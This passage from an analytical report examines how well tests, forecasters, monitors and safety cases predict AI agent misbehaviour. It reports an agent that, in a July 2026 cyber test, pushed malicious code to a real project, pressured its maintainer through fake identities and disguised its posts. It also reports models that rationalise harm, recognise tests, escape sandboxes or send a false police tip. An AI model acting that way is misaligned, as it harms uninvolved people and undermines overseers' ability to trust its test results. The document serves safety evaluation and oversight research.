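The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used by the two large models. It had the advantage of training on many labelled runs of the model it was predicting, while the large models were given none. But when a company uses a large model to read an agent's reasoning and judge what the agent will do next, that large model usually hasn't been given labelled runs of the agent either.

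The forecasters got some of their information from the reasoning text. For OLMo, the correlation for repeated answers was 0.57 with the reasoning and 0.32 without it. The reasoning made almost no difference to forecasts of the effect of removing text (0.72 with it and 0.71 without). A forecaster that saw only the prompt reached 0.35 for repeated answers, so a weak forecast was possible before the run.

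The forecaster did much worse on new material. When the researchers trained it on two of the three sets of prompts and tested it on the third, its correlation for repeated answers was 0.24 on the factual claims, 0.12 on the word problems and 0.005 on the logic puzzles. Up to 600 further training steps on the new set raised these correlations to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. Forecasts of the effect of removed text transferred better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 before the extra training. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well the method would work on very different tasks, and that practical use would require much broader training.

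A model can also give the same wrong or harmful answer every time, so predicting that it will repeat an answer does not show that the answer is safe. The researchers suggest that the method could learn to predict any behaviour that a program can label automatically, which might include unwanted deletions. Rare deletions would be hard to learn to predict, though. If every session had a one in 10,000 chance of a deletion, ten runs of each prompt would show no deletions for 99.9% of prompts, and the forecaster would have almost nothing to learn from.

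### From correct answers to unsafe conduct

Most of this evidence is about whether an answer is correct or stable, but several 2026 papers describe attempts to predict harmful conduct from its early steps.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 written accounts of someone carrying out a task, in matched ethical and unethical pairs. In one account, an admissions official publishes criteria, revises their weights and discusses how applicants fit with the faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they set up the selection of candidates with ties to particular professors. The predictor reads the account up to the first openly unethical step and must predict how it will end.

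The benchmark's score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of unethical accounts that receive a warning. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Human annotators scored 0.907 after the researchers excluded those who scored below 0.3. A linear probe on a large open model scored 0.774, and Gemma3-27B, a language model with no special training for the task, scored 0.839. Three purpose-built safety filters scored between 0.175 and 0.261, which suggests that training on openly harmful material doesn't teach a filter to recognise preparation. Letting models reason first usually lowered their scores.

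Half of the accounts are unethical, so a predictor that always gave a warning would score 0.667. The smallest model scored exactly that in all five subject areas, probably because it always gave a warning. The probe's score of 0.774 is therefore modest. A language model wrote the accounts as stories around a hidden aim, so they may be easier or harder to judge than the record of a real agent misbehaving.

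*SafetyDrift* (2026) follows an agent's session as it moves between states, which depend on what data the agent has accessed, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. From the rates at which sessions move between these states, it calculates the probability $v_i$ that a session in state $i$ will eventually break a safety rule:

$$v_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

A Markov chain can forecast whether an agent will break a rule during a session, using the probabilities of moving between states until the session ends safely or in a violation. Suppose an agent that has read private data has a 10% chance of breaking a rule at the next step, a 30% chance of finishing safely and a 60% chance of staying in the same state. Its eventual risk of breaking a rule is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.3)$, or 25%. The forecast usefully changes as the session goes on, but all sessions in the same state get the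 same number. The states are reference classes, and if they are defined without file names, the forecast can't reflect the danger in a file named "~".

Predictive guardrails forecast what each proposed action will lead to before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models' forecasts on recorded sessions of digital office work and simulated household tasks. The models judged whether the current action and later ones would break a rule, covering up to six actions in total for office work and three for household tasks.

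Models with good overall accuracy often missed many of the risky actions. This is possible because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. For several models, recall also fell sharply for predictions beyond the current action, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. Some models recovered at later steps, but good forecasts of the next action did not guarantee good forecasts further ahead.

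Zhao and colleagues then gave the forecasts to working agents. When consulting a forecast was optional, agents did so in 25% to 47% of the office tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but this corrected an unsafe action in at most a fifth of the cases counted. When the guardrail could block actions, all four agents broke fewer rules in office work but used 6.3 times as many tokens. In household tasks, one agent completed a larger share of tasks safely, and the other three completed a smaller share.

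A further test shows that a safety score can be misleading. The researchers reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail tended to block actions it had rated safe and allow those it had rated risky. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the safety score in office work rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so its safety score doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

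### When bad sessions are rare

In ordinary use, unsafe sessions are much rarer than in these tests. Suppose a predictor catches 90% of the sessions in which the coding agent would delete the wrong files and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a month of a million sessions looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
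| Good sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The predictor raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 0.9%. In general, for a failure rate $r$, a catch rate $s$ and a false alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sr}{sr + f(1-r)}$$

For half of its alarms to be right, the predictor could wrongly flag only about one good session in 11,000. On a test set in which half the sessions were bad, the same predictor would have a precision of 98.9%. AUROC would not show the problem either, because it does not depend on how common failures are. Even the human participants in *PreAct-Bench* would do badly when failures are this rare. If their precision and recall were equal, their score implies that they wrongly flagged about 9% of the ethical accounts. With one unethical case in 10,000, only about one in 1,000 of their warnings would then be right.

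Checking every step makes false alarms more frequent. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of harmless 200-call sessions.

An alarm that is usually wrong still contains information. In this example, it raises the programmer's risk from 0.01% to 0.9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 99,000. Whether that is useful depends on how people respond. If somebody spends a minute checking the agent's plan after each alarm, it takes 112 minutes of checking to catch each bad session. If each alarm stops the session, the company turns away 9,999 programmers whose files were safe in order to protect 90. An automatic backup is much less of a burden, and it lets the programmer ignore most of the alarms.

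## When behaviour in tests fails to carry over to real use

The failure rates and forecasts described so far all come from situations that somebody tested or recorded. Let $T$ be the mix of situations in the tests. Testers measure the average of $p(x)$ over $T$, but the company wants the average over the deployment distribution $D$. A predictor for single sessions also learns from $T$ which sessions tend to go wrong. Both the measured average and the predictor can mislead when real use brings situations unlike any in the tests, when the model recognises a test and behaves better in it, or when training has improved the model's behaviour only in situations like the tests.

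### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

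One of the agents, running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

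AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, all in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%), and the other was among 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 43 runs are therefore weaker evidence of the rate than 43 independent trials would be.

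Similar conduct was far rarer in Anthropic's own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search found four, or one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts searched offered no opportunity for a break-in. All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity evaluations where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. As an estimate of the risk in AISI's evaluation, one in 120 million would have been too low by a factor of tens of millions, because it comes from the wrong reference class.

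Anthropic had foreseen the general kind of behaviour. Its system card for Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. An agent had also put pressure on a maintainer before. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

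AISI nevertheless did not expect an agent to use its internet access against real people. It had not instructed the agent against this, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Whether the behaviour counts as foreseen depends on how broadly the prediction describes it. "Reckless in pursuit of a goal" covers the fake identities, but it also covers deleting a folder, and it gave AISI little guidance on which precautions to take.

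AISI could have recognised the occasion as risky, because it knew that the internet was open, the filters were off and nobody was watching the runs with a purpose-built monitor. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents did the same even with the instructions needed for the intended solution. These warning signs would have justified closing the internet connection, but they would not have identified the run. Mythos 5 took no such action in 34 of its 43 runs. Nobody could have named the victim either, whose project the agent found by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

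### What the replays showed

AISI then investigated why the attack on the maintainer happened, aiming to learn how misalignment contributed (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

The researchers compressed the record of the session, up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, into a summary like those a harness makes in long sessions. They edited the summary to find out what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known more, then let it continue from there. A second model, with no internet access, made up the results of Mythos 5's commands.

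They wrote 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times with none of these, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the attack. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. A safety case that used these answers to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong in the situation where the prediction mattered. Five other models also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm a real person. The gap between what the models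 said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by arguing that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 such invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they had no access to details of the training.

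In another experiment, the model was asked about the maintainer after each step of the attack. The longer it had been working, the more often it called the maintainer simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. A correct answer at the start of a session may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model will conclude later in the session.

### What a replay measures

A replay measures an elicitation probability after the event. In the situation with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. If the true chance of continuing had been below 89%, that result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This gives AISI a tight instance-level estimate for that situation, which developers almost never have before release.

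That estimate is for a session in which the agent has already found a target and prepared the code. The chance that a fresh run ends in an attack is

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{reaches this point}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{reaches this point})$$

The replays estimate only the last factor. If one run in 43 reaches this point, the risk at the start of a run is at most about 2%, even if the attack is certain from then on. The researchers also had to know that something had gone wrong at this point to choose it for the replay. Before the incident, nothing distinguished it from the vast number of other points in 122 long runs.

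The replays also did not exactly reproduce the original run. Mythos 5 resumed from a summary instead of the full record, and the researchers had first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. These differences make the absolute rates uncertain, but they affect the comparisons less because every version shared them. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that missing information about the maintainer did not cause the attack, since supplying it should otherwise have stopped at least some of the runs.

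### Rates over a hundred scenarios

Replaying one incident, even many times, can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 varied, simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of its failed attempts so far. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. In the table, the Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

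| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

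The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles it had met or expected, so its rate could rise if it were deployed where attacks are easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. That would be a better reason for confidence if it reasoned the same way outside tests.

GPT-5.5 also shows that a clean test record may be a poor guide to behaviour in a new situation. It made no delivery attempt in 500 runs, which would put its rate below 0.6% if the runs were independent, or below 3% if the five runs of each scenario count as one trial. Yet when the researchers placed it in the replay of the July incident, it frequently continued the attack that was already under way. In the scenarios, the model had to start an attack itself. The replay's broader definition of an attack explains part of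 the difference, but a safety case that cited the 500 clean runs would still have been misleading about how the model behaves in a situation like the replay.

General alignment scores did not carry over well either. Before the incident, Anthropic's system card rated Mythos 5's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in these scenarios Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. The real gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room. Even so, an average over many kinds of misconduct was a poor basis for predicting the rate of this one.

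### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they would misbehave. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better values and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

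The problem has since grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

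Some arithmetic shows how much weaker a low rate becomes. Let $w$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ its failure rate in those runs and $r_u$ its failure rate in the others. The testers measure

$$r_T = w\,r_s + (1-w)\,r_u$$

If suspicion does not change the model's behaviour, $r_s$ and $r_u$ are equal and the measured rate is no less informative. If a suspicious model always behaves well, $r_s$ is zero and $r_u = r_T/(1-w)$, so when $w$ is 96%, an unsuspecting model fails at 25 times the measured rate.

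Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. The model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of these scenarios, as it did in a different test. Its rate when it did not suspect a test could then be anything from near zero to 78%. The top of that range is unlikely, but the measured rate alone can't exclude it.

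A record of runs without failures is weakened as evidence in the same way. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 12 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, and they support a bound of only 22%. At the same rate of suspicion, a company that wanted to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for an unsuspecting agent would need 750,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

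This correction assumes that testers know when the model suspects a test. They usually learn this from its written reasoning, but according to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, the model's awareness of tests was significant and not always put into words. The runs in which a model suspects nothing may also be unrepresentative. A model may be most suspicious of the scenarios that offer the greatest opportunity for harm, which would leave testers with data mostly about the mild ones.

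Suspicion can also raise the measured rate of attacks. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack where it would otherwise hold back, so the test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% in the table hard to interpret. But in July, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

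UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage when they took over a session where it had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised against taking low rates at face value, because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios covered only some kinds of misconduct.

The best remedy would be tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI's replays of real conversations come close for everyday use, but it is harder to make a scenario look real when it gives an agent the chance to attack a stranger.

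### Training that improves behaviour only in some settings

A model can also behave well in tests without recognising them as tests, because its developer has trained it on similar situations. Anthropic's researchers have published evidence both for and against such training carrying over to other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some kinds of training improve behaviour even in situations very different from the training. They trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test built from fictional dilemmas where the model itself could misbehave. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why.

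They also trained a model directly on cases resembling the test. This improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. If they had relied on the test score alone, they would have concluded that the training had worked.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), gave a less hopeful overall judgement. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed that training can carry over, and that it does so much better with some methods than with others. A developer can cite the experiments as a reason to choose one training method over another, but would need separate evidence that the method had worked for the model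 in the safety case.

Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's conduct by teaching it to give good advice. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 carried out an attack even though it could already judge correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, tests that consist of questions will overstate how safely an agent behaves when working on such tasks.

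The company with the coding agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its tests show that the agent deletes files through symbolic links. The company trains the agent on 500 folders that contain such links, reruns the tests and finds no wrong deletions. This result supports a claim about folders like these. But they no longer represent the wider range of situations in which a careless command reaches files elsewhere, because training may have corrected the agent's behaviour only in folders like these. To test the wider claim, the company would need situations that differ from the training examples, preferably chosen by people who have not seen those examples.

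### A false tip to the police

Another case from July 2026 had far milder effects. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the submission.

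Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action. It describes the known cases as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact.

Developers could have foreseen that an agent able to use websites would sometimes submit a form it should not, but they would have been much less likely to list a false murder tip among the possible results. Predicting that specific case would have required knowing which page the agent would open and what it would type there. A rule that stopped the agent from submitting forms outside a list of approved test sites would have prevented the tip to the police website even if nobody had predicted it. Anthropic later went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

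Testers could still use a replay to estimate how often Haiku 4.5 submits the tip, and whether a notice that the site is real makes a difference. They would have to build a copy of the website, since they could not keep sending false tips to the real one, and restart the session shortly before the agent opened the form. The replay would not show how often agents come across such forms in ordinary work, which would require records of real sessions and a way to find the bad ones.

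These incidents are hard to find, as the two-month delay suggests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins but missed one from January 2026 because it had overlooked a set of sessions with internet access. AISI discovered the July attack only because the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, set off a general security alert. Järviniemi and colleagues also report Anthropic's conclusion that its own monitor would probably have missed one of the break-ins, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Researchers can replay only the incidents that somebody noticed, and fewer will be noticed if a model convincingly explains away its misconduct.

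## What published safety cases claim and what their evidence supports

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for incidents to reveal how it behaves. The safety case has to rest on evidence available beforehand, and developers have mostly relied on three arguments: the model can't do the harm, safeguards around it would limit the harm, or the model wouldn't do it. For deliberate harm, each argument concerns one factor in a product. In a situation $x$,

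$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(\text{tries} \mid x)\;P(\text{able} \mid \text{tries}, x)\;P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{tries, able}, x)$$

If any factor is zero in every situation, nobody needs to know the other two.

| Argument | Factor | Level of the claim | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Able | Universal, about ability | The tests brought out everything the model can do, the harm requires the tested ability, and the ability will not grow before the case expires |
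| Safeguards | Safeguards fail | Universal or a rate, about the whole system | The safeguards are running, cover every route to the harm, and don't fail for the same reason that the model misbehaves |
| Propensity | Tries | Universal or a rate, about behaviour | The model behaves in real use as it did in the tests |

Inability arguments remove the need for instance-level predictions. If a model can't break into a bank in any session, nobody has to predict which sessions it would try in. But the developer then has to defend a universal claim, which no number of failed attempts can prove. Such a claim is more believable about an ability than about a tendency, because rewording a prompt is less likely to give a model a difficult skill than to change how it uses the skills it has. Better tools or more time can still extend what the model can do.

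If a safeguard works in every session, as read-only access to a folder does, the developer also does not need to predict which session will go wrong. A monitor that catches 99% of staged attacks supports only a claim about its catch rate, and that rate may not hold if an attacker, or the model itself, can choose to act when the monitor is weakest.

A propensity argument has no such shortcut because it is itself a prediction of behaviour. If one bad session could be catastrophic, the developer needs to claim either that no session will go badly or that the rate of bad sessions is far lower than testing can confirm. This helps explain why developers have preferred to argue, while they could, that their models are unable to cause such harm.

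None of this covers accidents. The coding agent that erased a home directory by mishandling the name "~" wasn't trying to do harm, and a less capable agent might make that mistake more often.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. The argument has this form:

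1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and it requires only one of the two abilities to be missing. This makes the argument stronger than one that relies on the absence of a single ability, but how much stronger depends on how the doubts about the two abilities are related. Suppose a reader gives each ability a 20% chance of being present despite the test results. The chance that the model has both is 4% if the two doubts are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if the same flaw in the testing would have hidden both abilities.

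*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by an outside team of six, who spent about one day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praise DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and publishing its tests. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research.

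The reviewers had trouble establishing what the claim covered. DeepMind applied it to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and the software around it. DeepMind had therefore not specified the class of situations its universal claim covered. The reviewers also had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

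### Whether severe harm takes stealth

DeepMind supported its first premise by comparing AI to human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without such skill, and found two. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

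Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both accidents show that ordinary controls can let through a single change that causes enormous damage, though they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. A misaligned AI with access to the same kind of update system might need to hide its purpose only once, which is much easier than long-term deception by a master spy.

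The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. An AI works faster than a person and can produce more than people have time to check. Many copies of an AI may also make the same mistake at once, whereas employees rarely all act against their employer at the same time.

The reviewers also said that a current model might weaken Google's safety systems, deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and that a later model might then exploit the weakness. A claim limited to what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do by itself would leave out the model's contribution to that harm.

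### From test tasks to real deployment

DeepMind relied on a small set of tests that stood in for real scheming to support the premise that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the abilities. The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but the reviewers chose not to estimate any because the tests overlapped and the estimates would have been largely guesswork.

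The reviewers reached the same verdict for stealth and for situational awareness. The results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacked the ability in any form that mattered for deployment. The second claim is stronger because it must also hold in real use, where an agent might have things it lacked in the tests, such as extra tools or information gathered over a long session. It also requires ruling out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, and the reviewers found that DeepMind had not done so.

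More runs of the same tests would reduce the uncertainty about the tasks but would not narrow that gap. The reviewers concluded that when nobody understands a model's workings, tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes deployment decision. They consider these shortcomings typical of the field rather than peculiar to DeepMind.

The claim also needed an end date. The safety case relied on the product lacking two abilities, and DeepMind was presumably working to increase one of them, situational awareness, because it makes an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

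A customer would find DeepMind's argument harder to use than DeepMind would. Barrett and Bloomfield, with other colleagues, tried using it as a customer in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They imagined RobotCorp, a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. They began with DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component, as a carmaker might use a supplier's safety case for brakes, but had to withdraw the part about oversight.

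They also ran into problems of timing: how long a response takes once somebody detects a problem, how much more capable the AI might become while the claim is in force, and what to do about code already in robots that RobotCorp has sold. They note that AI developers don't currently give customers component safety cases. Without one, RobotCorp has to work out what the agent might do in its factory from claims about a model that somebody else tested for other purposes.

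### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic made the broader claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

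The reason for the agreement affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the model can't do enough damage, the conclusion weakens with every improvement in its capabilities, whereas a somewhat more capable version of a model with good values and strong safeguards might be about as safe. In November, METR added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was accelerating. If so, an argument based on the models' limits will go out of date sooner than readers of the report would have expected.

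METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That weakens the report as evidence even if its conclusion is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the methods would produce a finding of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the risk was high should still see a chance of about 8.6% after the finding.

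Anthropic withheld some examples from the published report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would have trusted that safeguard too much.

### When a model is able to do the harm

The inability argument is becoming harder to make for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of ability in the company's safety rules. UK AISI later tested the released model and reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network,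 and a setup error had given the models extra access, but a developer could hardly cite those runs as evidence of inability.

During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The arguments from limited ability and from monitoring had looked like separate lines of defence, but OpenAI used its estimate of the model's ability to decide whether to monitor it, so one mistake removed both.

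OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, it adds about 20% to the computation. This gives a rough idea of the extra computation needed when the decision to monitor no longer depends on estimates of a model's ability.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

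In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

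*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist Bu Shuqing for a Chinese financial news site, summarises OpenAI's guidelines. The documentation should cover three layers. For alignment training, people and AI systems check the data and repair faulty exercises that would reward cheating, and researchers watch for models that change their behaviour because they recognise a test. For containment, engineers secure the sandbox and the research systems that run it, and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, the system should catch nearly all known kinds of misconduct, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

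Once the team has written its case, another member of staff looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that may invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

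Much of this is useful even if the developer's predictions are wrong. An automatic pause doesn't require anyone to know which session will go wrong, and a sealed record lets investigators examine a bad session afterwards. The guidelines recommend rerunning such sessions to find the cause, as UK AISI did after the July 2026 incident.

The weak point is the reference to *known* kinds of misconduct. A monitor can't be expected to flag misconduct it wasn't designed to detect, and the automatic pause begins only after an alert. The model also keeps changing during training, so tests of one version are only indirect evidence about later ones. The people with a veto are executives of the company that wants to finish the run. Their veto may be enough to stop a plainly reckless run, but it gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an independent review would.

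### Whether safety cases can work for advanced AI

Writers on AI often cite the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to use them. Feakins and colleagues point out that this record supports using them only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. Safety engineers identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, and reduce and monitor the risk from the start of development until the system is retired. For a language model, reducing the risk might mean changing the training data so that the model learns less about biological or chemical weapons. Feakins and colleagues also warn of what engineers call "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

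OpenAI's guidelines extend the safety case back into training, which partly answers the criticism that AI safety cases begin only at release. Other parts of the traditional method are harder to apply to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that a traditional case depends on well-understood components that respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. When that holds, a claim about a type of valve also applies to each valve of that type, apart from manufacturing faults and wear, but language models lack this link between type-level and instance-level claims.

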